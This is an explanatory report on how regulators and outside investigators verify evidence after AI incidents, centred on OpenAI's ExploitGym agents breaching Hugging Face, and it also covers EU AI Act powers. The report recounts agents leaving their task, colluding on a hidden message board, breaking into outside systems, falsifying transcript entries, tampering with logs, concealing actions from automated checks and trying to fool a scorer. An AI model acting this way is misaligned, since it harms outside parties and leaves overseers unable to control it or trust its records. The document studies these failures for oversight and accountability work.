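# How regulators and auditors verify evidence about AI incidents

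## What evidence does an AI incident leave, and what does it mean to verify it?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or failure causes harm or breaks the limits that people set for it. Recent cases listed in Wei and Heim (2025), *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include a $25.6 million scam that AI helped to perpetrate and an AI system's accidental deletion of all of a company's code. Most of the evidence sits with the company that built the system or the company that ran it, so regulators, auditors and independent researchers first have to obtain the records. They then have to verify them, which means checking whether the records are genuine, whether any are missing, and whether they support the company's conclusions.

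Official definitions differ on whether an incident requires harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, requires injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment (quoted in Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025). It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a hazard. Wei and Heim also count near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, and they found no consensus definition as of July 2025. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a voluntary guide from the US standards institute NIST and two federal security agencies, NSA and CISA, instead defines a "control incident" by the actions of an agent, an AI model that acts through software tools over many steps ("super intelligence"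 is the US government's current name for advanced AI). A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not those actions reach an outside party.

An episode that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 is hard to classify under these definitions. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the company was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them. The episode looks like a hazard at most under the OECD's test, but it is probably a control incident under the agencies' test, because the model left the task its operator had set. The label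 matters because a company that does not regard an event as an incident has less reason to keep the logs.

### Reporting, investigating and auditing

The developer is the company that trains a model. EU law uses "provider" for whoever places a model or system on the market. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. A regulator is a public authority with legal powers over developers or deployers. An audit body, which may be public or private, checks records and systems against a stated standard. An outside investigator is a person or group not on the developer's staff who reconstructs an incident, with or without legal powers.

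One company can fill several of these roles. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in an internal evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. OpenAI was both the developer and the operator, and it investigated itself. It says it used advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to "validate key findings". The outside investigators were two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total, according to their report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

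Reporting an incident involves much less than investigating one. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, defines incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated authority after an event that meets set criteria. The reporter often writes before anyone knows the cause, and the Forum warns that deadlines which assume the root-cause analysis is finished produce unreliable reports. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses this by splitting reporting into stages. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) gives the timetable as a first report within 2 to 15 days depending on severity, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. The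 developer still does the root-cause analysis in those reports.

An investigation works backwards from one event, while an audit checks whether a company meets a standard, even if nothing has gone wrong. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, draw a similar line between auditing and forensics. They add that forensic findings must withstand challenge in court, before a regulator or in a contract dispute, a stricter requirement than engineers place on their everyday monitoring data. American state law currently provides more for reporting and auditing than for investigation. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, notes that California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents but don't specify what investigation follows or what evidence the developer must keep.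 Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit. A developer could pass that audit and file every report on time without anyone outside the company having reconstructed what happened in an incident.

The Frontier Model Forum and GovAI disagree about whether reporting near misses should be mandatory. The Forum would leave most of them to voluntary sharing, arguing that broad mandatory triggers bury serious reports in trivial ones. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and independent investigation of the serious ones. The Forum's concern about volume is reasonable, but voluntary sharing lets the company decide which events outsiders hear about, and investigators cannot test evidence from an event that nobody disclosed.

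### The records and who holds them

An invented case shows where the evidence lies. A software company hosts appointment databases for dental clinics and runs a customer-service agent on a model rented from a developer. In a support chat, one clinic chain asks the agent to clear out duplicate bookings. A few minutes later, the chain's entire database is gone. The software company is the deployer, and the clinic chain is the affected party.

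| Evidence | What it could show about the deletion | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript (the record of the agent's run) | The clinic's request, the agent's replies and actions, and their order | Deployer; also the developer, if it retains customers' data |
| Chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts) | The reason the model gave for the deletion | Developer; sometimes the deployer |
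| Tool-call logs (single actions through software) | The exact command and the database's response | Deployer, or whoever runs the tool |
| Infrastructure logs | Which account sent the command, and from which machine | Deployer and its cloud host |
| Model version and settings | Which model handled the request, under what instructions | Split between developer and deployer |
| Weights (the numbers learned in training) | Whether the fault lies in the model itself | Developer |
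| Training data | Whether the model learned the behaviour from particular examples | Developer |
| Staff testimony | Who gave the agent its permissions, and why | Employees of both companies |
| The affected party's own records | The clinic's copy of the chat, its backups, the time the bookings vanished | Clinic chain |

No single party has all of this. Ezell and colleagues point out that even a full activity log can lack facts that only the user knows, such as which accounts and permissions the user gave the agent. The clinic chain, which suffered the harm, holds the least. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, the evidence closest to the event disappears first, while the evidence that lasts longest and best explains a cause, such as weights and training data, usually stays with the developer. They rank the contents of the processors' memory as the fastest to decay, because the next request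 may overwrite them. Next is the full text that the model had in front of it when it acted, which is usually lost with the request unless someone logged it. Stored logs last longer, though not as long as weights and training data.

METR's requests after the Hugging Face incident give an idea of what a thorough investigation would take. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR requested the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts, staff interviews, and searches of the training data to see how often similar behaviour occurred during training.

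### Why this evidence differs from wreckage

AI logs often expire on a schedule set for cost or privacy reasons, whereas plane crash investigators can store the wreckage and return to it months later. *Microsoft spotlights agent identity preview in a week of government scrutiny* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Microsoft's identity system keeps agents' sign-in and audit logs for between 7 and 30 days unless the customer routes them elsewhere. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its usage policies. Under "zero data retention" agreements with some customers, developers do not store prompts and outputs by default, though exceptions vary by developer and include storage that the law requires. According to *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their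 AI did* (Robinson, 2026), the US Justice Department asked prosecutors in a memorandum of 3 December 2026 to assess whether a company can justify this practice. The memorandum creates no new duty to keep records.

The model may also be unavailable. A developer can update or retire a model between the incident and the investigation without telling anyone, and an outsider who then tests the service is testing a different model or version. In the Hugging Face incident, the main model was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so outsiders could not have tested it without the company's cooperation.

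Even with the right model, a rerun may produce a different result, because models commonly generate text partly at random. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list other conditions that affect a replay, including the inference settings, the state of the tools and the documents the system retrieved. A rerun in which the customer-service agent leaves the database alone therefore does not show that it did so during the original run.

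An AI incident can also leave a chain of thought, the model's written reasoning, which has no counterpart in physical wreckage. It can be very useful, but it is easy to over-trust. Ezell and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2025), in which OpenAI's models wrote about gaming their tests before doing so, and Turpin and colleagues (2023), which found that a chain of thought does not always reflect the reasoning that produced the answer. Baker and colleagues also found that penalising a model for writing about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour. An investigator therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model before deciding how far to trust its stated reasons.

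### Five things to verify

Suppose the software company hands over a log that records the agent issuing the delete command at 14:07. The log is authentic if nobody and nothing has altered it. Investigators can compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if the file changes, but if they receive the file three days after the deletion, the hash can reveal only changes made after they compute it. They need a copy that the software company did not control, such as the clinic's chat record or the cloud host's logs, to check for earlier changes. Agents as well as staff might alter a log. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation* that agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs.

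A genuine log may still be incomplete. The 14:07 log begins when the clinic opens the chat, so it omits a separate session the day before, in which an engineer gave the agent administrator rights and told it that the clinic's database was a test copy. Every line of the log is true, but a reader who has only that log will blame the model for something that a person set up. Completeness depends heavily on who chose where the record starts and ends. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI defined the period under review, 7 to 13 July.

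Attributing an incident means identifying both the model that acted and the organisation whose system it acted in. The delete command came from an account called "support", which the agent shares with four employees and a nightly clean-up script, so the log alone does not establish that the agent sent it. Microsoft is previewing a partial remedy that gives each agent its own identity, so that a company's records can show which agent asked for access. The model is harder to identify, because the software company may believe it was renting one version when the developer had already switched it to another. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for attestation, a verifiable and timestamped link between a behaviour and the exact model and settings behind it, and regard it as a missing tool. Public attribution can also come later than disclosure. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*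 (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that Hugging Face disclosed an autonomous agent's attack on 16 July, and that OpenAI announced only on 21 July that its models had driven it.

A genuine and complete log can still mislead investigators about what caused an incident. The software company's program automatically records "confirmed: yes" next to the delete command for any account with administrator rights, but the company takes the entry to mean that the clinic approved the deletion. Investigators could correct this error by questioning an engineer or reading the code, but not by collecting more log entries.

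Several explanations are still possible at this point, and more than one can be true. Ezell and colleagues sort them into system factors (here, software that never asks for a real confirmation), contextual factors (the administrator rights and the false remark about a test copy) and cognitive errors. Cognitive errors are observable failures, such as misreading a request, and the term doesn't imply a human-like mind. Investigators can tell the explanations apart by rerunning the event with one condition changed. If the agent wrote that the clinic wanted a full reset, but it still deletes the database when the request names only a single duplicate booking, its stated reason probably didn't cause the deletion. The cause can also change how the event is classified. If an attacker had hidden the delete instruction in a support message, the deletion would count as an instructed action under the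 NIST, NSA and CISA guide, and so not primarily as a control incident.

How confidently someone can identify the cause of an AI incident depends on the evidence they can access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer, with the weights and training data, traces the behaviour to corrupted training examples with high confidence. The deployer, with logs and prompts, reaches medium confidence. The regulator sees only outputs and can show the harmful pattern, but cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or its inputs. These confidence levels take account of each party's access but not its honesty, and the developer, whose finding is the most confident, has a good deal to lose. Even full access does not guarantee an answer. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025,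 the company could write only that a combination of changes "may have played a part".

Finally, investigators check the remedy. The software company announces that it has withdrawn the agent's administrator rights and added a real confirmation step. Investigators have to confirm that the change is live in the system clinics use and that it also covers other commands that destroy data. They also have to run the agent many times, because its behaviour varies. If the faulty agent deleted the database in 1% of runs, it would still complete 100 independent test runs without a deletion about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). Roughly 300 runs would bring that chance down to 5%, but only if the tests reproduce the original conditions.

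Outsiders can rarely verify real repairs. Researchers reported EchoLeak, a flaw that let a malicious email make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal private data, and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues conclude that judging the fix would take detailed activity logs, the model's reasoning traces and the change records for Copilot's defences, none of which the public advisories contained.

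## What could outside investigators establish about the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident?

Outside investigators established in some detail what OpenAI's agents did between 7 and 13 July 2026, but were less sure why they did it. They did not examine how OpenAI's training had produced the behaviour, how its staff had handled earlier warnings, or whether its repairs work, because those subjects were outside the terms of the investigation.

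### The incident

In early July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software weakness, with tens of thousands of agents at once. It ran the models without some of the safeguards used in its public products, to measure their full abilities. Most of the agents that later attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research prototype, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. Some ExploitGym tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, discovered that they could leave messages for each other on an internal system, and began reaching the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

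Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and gave the first public account in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July. The company had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, and had determined that an autonomous AI agent system was responsible. Its staff used AI to analyse the logs and reconstructed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions in hours instead of days, according to Free Press Journal's *Explained* (2026). The logs were good evidence of what the attacker had done, but Hugging Face could not tell which model was behind the attack, as Underhill noted in *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* (2026).

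OpenAI supplied the missing evidence, though it took a few days to realise it had it. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. A monitoring alert on 19 July led OpenAI staff to suspicious activity by the company's own agents, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face then confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and said its own investigation had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI made its findings public on 21 July.

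This match is some of the strongest evidence in the case, because the two companies collected their records separately before comparing them. Their later accounts are less independent of each other. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to the longer post-mortem Hugging Face published in late July.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and began work on its premises that evening. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August, for a total of six days. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

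The agreement set seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend them for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the design of ExploitGym contribute to the behaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones in a proposal for such investigations that METR had published a day earlier. OpenAI asked for the seventh. Three other questions from METR's proposal were left out: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. The parties also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation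 and planned repairs.

The question OpenAI added was fair, and the answer was yes. The investigators could trace the behaviour to faulty test tasks, but because training was out of scope, they could not say how much OpenAI's training had contributed. OpenAI examined this itself and reports that training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. Outsiders have only OpenAI's account of the extent.

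OpenAI set a review period of 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the material the investigators saw dated from 7 July or later, and they saw only one transcript from before 6 July. OpenAI said it chose the start date because a model first gained administrator access to the internal system that day, but the investigators had no remit to confirm this. The end date has better support. OpenAI said the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened on 13 July, Hugging Face reports cutting off the intruders that day, and the transcripts match both accounts. The period leaves out May, when agents began leaving each other messages during training, and the days after 13 July, when agents broke into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

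The investigators could not run the research prototype. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that nobody could rerun the event with one condition changed, so conclusions about why the prototype acted as it did rest on what it wrote at the time. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had to ask for each dataset, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to find out how the company had put the datasets together.

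### How a larger dataset changed the findings

On the first visit, OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 selected transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the agents' message board. When they asked for more, they received about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, a copy of 1.2 million entries from the main board. Most entries were fragments of files. After piecing the fragments together, the investigators had roughly 6,000 files and 63,000 ordinary messages, plus a few thousand more that they could not classify. In their first draft, they told OpenAI that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data were.

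OpenAI had assembled these first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. They were an unreliable sample of the whole incident because agents could have helped in ways that the search terms did not capture, though a security team tracing a break-in might reasonably start with such a search.

On the second visit, the investigators checked how much of the relevant agent activity their transcripts covered. They took 100 random messages from the board, found that 15 were about the attack on Hugging Face, and looked for the agents that had written those 15. They found only three of those agents in their transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the exercise with 2,000 messages, of which about 300 were clearly about the attack, and traced a quarter of them. It estimated that the dataset held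 roughly 30% of the relevant agent activity.

The investigators had already proposed a broader dataset on 3 August, but offered to publish without it if they could state the limits. OpenAI chose publication without it, saying that the full data would take much longer to collect. After the tracing results, OpenAI gathered a larger set and invited the investigators back. The new set included every ExploitGym run by the research prototype or GPT-5.6 Sol between 7 and 13 July whose transcript mentioned the main message board. It contained 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the prototype and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, which brought the total with the earlier transcripts to about 1,300. Selecting transcripts this way is a considerable improvement because it does not depend on OpenAI's judgement about which agents mattered.

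After the second visit, Wijk and colleagues were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. Once they had nearly all the transcripts, they could match messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and follow projects that involved hundreds of agents. They learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a project stage, was the name of two successive agents, one of which had given out hundreds of assignments. They also found falsified records that an earlier search for deception had missed. They would have learned none of this if they had stopped after the two days originally planned.

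### Completeness, timing and altered records

The investigators repeated the tracing test on the final dataset. They drew 100 messages from the week of 7 to 13 July and had an AI agent search every transcript for the action that produced each message. It found the exact action for 93. For six more it found a likely author but not the action, mostly because the transcript ended early or was missing a stretch of activity. It could not find an author for the remaining message.

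From this, the investigators estimate that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the board's activity that week, and that the transcripts record a bit over 90% of it. The sample is small for such claims, since finding 93 out of 100 is compatible with a true figure between about 86% and 97%. But a second method gives some support, estimating that around 3 to 4% of the activity was lost when agents' software environments reset.

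These percentages describe only messages that were still on the main board. Agents also communicated elsewhere, though OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages on that internal system. The investigators found this estimate consistent with what they saw but did not check it carefully. The sample also excludes any deleted messages. The investigators searched the transcripts for deletions and found attempts but none that succeeded. However, they had no transcripts from the last days before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, and by then agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents materially changed the board, but they do not rule it out.

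The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI said it could not recover the missing times with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by checking its computer's clock. They treated these as fixed points and spaced the other actions evenly between them.

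The investigators tested the method by hiding a known time, estimating it from its neighbours and comparing the estimate with the real value. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates fell within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. These results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and times within a cluster are easier to estimate. The investigators also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. The ten that were fixed points matched to within seconds, and the ten that were estimates were within a few minutes.

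That is accurate enough to show hundreds of agents joining the attack in the hours after one of them shared a working technique, but probably not to establish which of two agents had an idea first. The result also agrees well with OpenAI's timeline. OpenAI puts the first command an agent ran on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on 11 July, and the investigators put it at about 16:00. The two reports differ more on other details. OpenAI counts 14 valid Hugging Face credentials that an agent found on 10 July, while Wijk and colleagues mention two. Neither report explains the difference.

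OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators noticed no sign that it had. However, the agents themselves had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the falsifications the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. The investigators accept that a more ambitious falsification might leave no visible trace, but argue that if there had been any, they would have expected to find some of intermediate ambition too, and they found none. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on an AI search that missed several cases the investigators knew about from other evidence.

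### The answers, and the disagreement about motive

Wijk and colleagues call their answers preliminary, and some are much firmer than others.

| Question | Answer | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Models | About 95% of the agents ran on the research prototype and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI redacted some context about the prototype's training and use |
| Instructions | ExploitGym tasks that permitted one specified method; later, requests from other agents | Whether training had taught agents to follow such requests was out of scope |
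| Sequence | Message board on 8 July, credentials on 10 July, mass attack on 11 July, decline from 12 July | The investigators do not know why many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July |
| Reasoning | Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and joined anyway | AI sorted the stated reasons, with little human checking |
| Concealment | Frequent towards automated checks, rare towards people | The searches could have missed a few serious cases |
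| Collaboration | About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack | Some communication took place elsewhere |
| Effect of the test | Impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat | The role of training was out of scope |

OpenAI's figures support the last answer. Its version of the test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this unsolved group.

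The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find or steal solutions to the test. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could already produce the required answers within hours of finding each other, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers. In their account, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. METR and Redwood repeated this account to Forlini for *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

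The evidence favors the investigators' version but doesn't settle the matter. The investigators had an AI agent classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, but 89 were also interested in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30%. The investigators say the two motives were often hard to tell apart, and they didn't have time to review the classifications carefully. The motive matters for prevention because better protection for the solutions would help against agents that steal answers, but would do little about agents that already have an answer and are trying to deceive whoever grades it.

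### AI as the investigator's assistant

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) long, so the three investigators could have read only a small fraction of them in six days. They delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators estimate that this used about $400,000 of credits, which OpenAI provided free. OpenAI also raised the speed limit on the analysis tenfold between the first visit and the last. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, highlighted the investigators' warning that relying on agents could weaken their work.

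Some of the errors took a while to find. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A subtler problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one episode, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, it replied that the first may have overstated how worrying the episode was.

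GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the incident. Wijk and colleagues note that it had worked with other agents on things it knew were out of bounds, and that reading about this collusion might make it more likely to collude again. They did not catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have. Hugging Face had used GLM 5.2, an openly available model from a different developer, for its own reconstruction, according to its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The METR and Redwood analysis ran overwhelmingly on OpenAI's models. Repeating part of it with an unrelated model on OpenAI's premises would have been a useful check, though that model could also make mistakes.

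How much this matters depends on the finding. A person can check whether a quoted message appears in a transcript, and OpenAI repeated the early tracing exercise on a larger sample. Claims that something did not happen are more likely to be wrong if a search missed cases. For example, the investigators report that no agent alerted a human to the attack and that only between three and six considered doing so. If the search missed cases, as the search for falsified records did, the true numbers could be higher. The investigators ran twelve such searches across the full set of transcripts and did not have time to read much of the output from several of them.

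The investigators believe that a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They also say that they could not have done anything similar in the time they had without AI. Both claims seem right, and they suggest that more people and more days on site would have improved the report more than better prompts would.

### Who controlled the text

OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information from the published report, but METR and Redwood could still describe the general scope and terms of their work. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details about the length of the transcripts, the resets and the prototype's training.

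The report opens by stating that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. This is useful because readers learn whether the investigators think something important is missing, even when the investigators cannot say what it is. Readers still have to trust that judgement, and they cannot check the paraphrases against the originals.

Drafts went back and forth between the investigators and OpenAI from 1 to 24 August. OpenAI's comments went beyond redactions, and the investigators changed "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response. By then they were usually working away from OpenAI's offices and could no longer consult the transcripts. Several footnotes reflect this, including one where they write that they cannot confirm whether an agent ran an experiment it had agreed to.

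METR needs good relations with AI companies to do its work. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that they were conscious that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this affected judgement calls in the drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims.

Few investigators would volunteer this admission, which is a reason to trust them. But they do not identify the judgement calls, so readers cannot allow for them in a particular passage. The pressure probably affected wording and emphasis more than the counts and error rates, which would have been difficult to soften. Any investigation that depends on an invitation faces the same pressure. State authorities do not need an invitation, and by late August Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs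 weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as the outside investigators' report. OpenAI's report covers much more, from the first messages between agents in training to the planned repairs. The METR and Redwood investigators did not see it before publication, and checking it was not part of their job.

Some of OpenAI's account reflects badly on the company. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using such a board, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also found that unauthorised probing of the systems around an agent had increased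 over one of the training runs behind the research prototype. These admissions are probably reliable, because a company has little reason to invent them, but they do not show that the account is complete.

The report also gives outsiders little to check. Forlini notes that it omits the exact prompt OpenAI gave the agents and contains no code excerpts, whereas Hugging Face's post-mortem includes specific lines of code and evidence from its systems. Hugging Face can compare OpenAI's description of the break-in with its own logs, but nobody outside OpenAI has separate records of what happened inside the company.

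CrowdStrike's role does not fill this gap, because OpenAI's report does not identify the findings the firm helped to validate or explain how the firm tested them. Readers therefore cannot tell whether its work was thorough. OpenAI describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts retained to assist its outside lawyers.

The two reports appear to conflict on one point. OpenAI writes that it observed agents trying to manipulate the record of their actions, but that none of these attempts affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Yet the investigators found falsified entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read a different record, or if OpenAI was describing other runs. This discrepancy needs to be resolved because OpenAI's plan to prevent a repeat relies heavily on monitoring what agents write and do.

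The METR and Redwood investigation did not test several other claims:

- OpenAI says that the incident had no impact on customer data.
- It attests that replacing the internal system on 6 July erased the earlier message board, and that no critical steps took place in the preceding days for which the investigators had no records.
- It says that the agents' break-in to its own infrastructure played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.
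- It reports that the tendency to compromise systems during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when a model runs with the settings of its public products.
- It says that its current monitoring would have caught the initial activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The last claim would be among the easier ones to check. An outsider would need the monitoring system, the original transcripts and the rule for raising an alert, and could then run the system on the records from early July to see when it raised one. The outsider would also need to know whether OpenAI had adjusted the system after studying those transcripts, since a system tuned to one incident will naturally detect it.

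## What can European regulators demand after an incident?

European regulators can require the developer of a general-purpose AI model to provide documents, answer questions and give them access to the model. They can fine a developer that refuses or misleads them. As written, these powers go well beyond what OpenAI granted its outside investigators. But the law does not require regulators to use them after an incident, and lawyers disagree about whether the law covers a model that a company is still testing.

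### Which rules apply now

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the high-risk rules. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models. These rules include extra duties for the most advanced models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk".

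In July 2026, EU lawmakers amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). They postponed most duties for high-risk AI systems nine days before those duties were due to apply. They also gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

| Duty or power | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Developers' reports of serious incidents involving the most advanced general-purpose models (Article 55) | 2 August 2025 |
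| The Commission's powers to demand information and model access, and to impose fines (Articles 91, 92 and 101) | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers' reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems (Article 73) | 2 August 2026, though probably with little effect yet |
| Log-keeping and other duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education | 2 December 2027 |
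| The same duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement set out in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* covers the part of the Act that determines which systems are high-risk, but not the chapter that contains the Article 73 reporting duty. A provider could therefore argue that it owes no Article 73 report before December 2027, because no system legally counts as high-risk until then. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also describes a grace period for systems already on the market by the new dates. Most of these systems come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, so Article 73 may produce few reports for some years.

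### Incidents involving high-risk systems

The Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition does not cover near misses.

Suppose an employer in Spain discovers in 2029 that its new screening software has been rejecting applicants because of their ethnicity. This would probably breach fundamental rights obligations. The employer, as deployer, tells the software's provider, and the provider reports to the Spanish market surveillance authority because the incident occurred in Spain. If the AI Office supervises the system, for instance because the same company made the software and its underlying general-purpose model, the report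 may go to the AI Office instead.

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page requires the provider to report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit falls to 10 days if someone has died, and to two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach that harms people in several member states. The provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

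These time limits should stop a provider from waiting for a full root-cause analysis before reporting. However, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reads them as starting only once the provider also sees at least a likely causal link. If that reading is right, an authority that suspects a late report has to find out when the provider first linked the harm to its software. The evidence is probably in the provider's internal messages.

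The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025. The European Commission (2025) produced a draft that September, which does not cover incidents involving general-purpose models under Article 55. According to Taylor Wessing, the assessment of property damage under the draft depends partly on how permanent the damage is, and the draft bases its approach to environmental harm on directives that presume irreversible or long-lasting damage. A company that restores a deleted database from a backup within an hour might therefore not have to report the incident. The lost bookings in the earlier invented example of the dental clinics would probably fall outside Article 73 anyway, because an ordinary customer-service agent is not a high-risk system.

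After reporting an incident, the provider must carry out its own investigation, assess the risk, take corrective action and cooperate with the authorities. It must also inform them before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. It does not need their permission, however, and it could argue that an urgent repair is not an "investigation" and so requires no notice. Article 73 also does not require the provider to keep a copy of the original system, so a careful authority would ask for one on the first day. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures, such as a recall, and must notify the Commission immediately.

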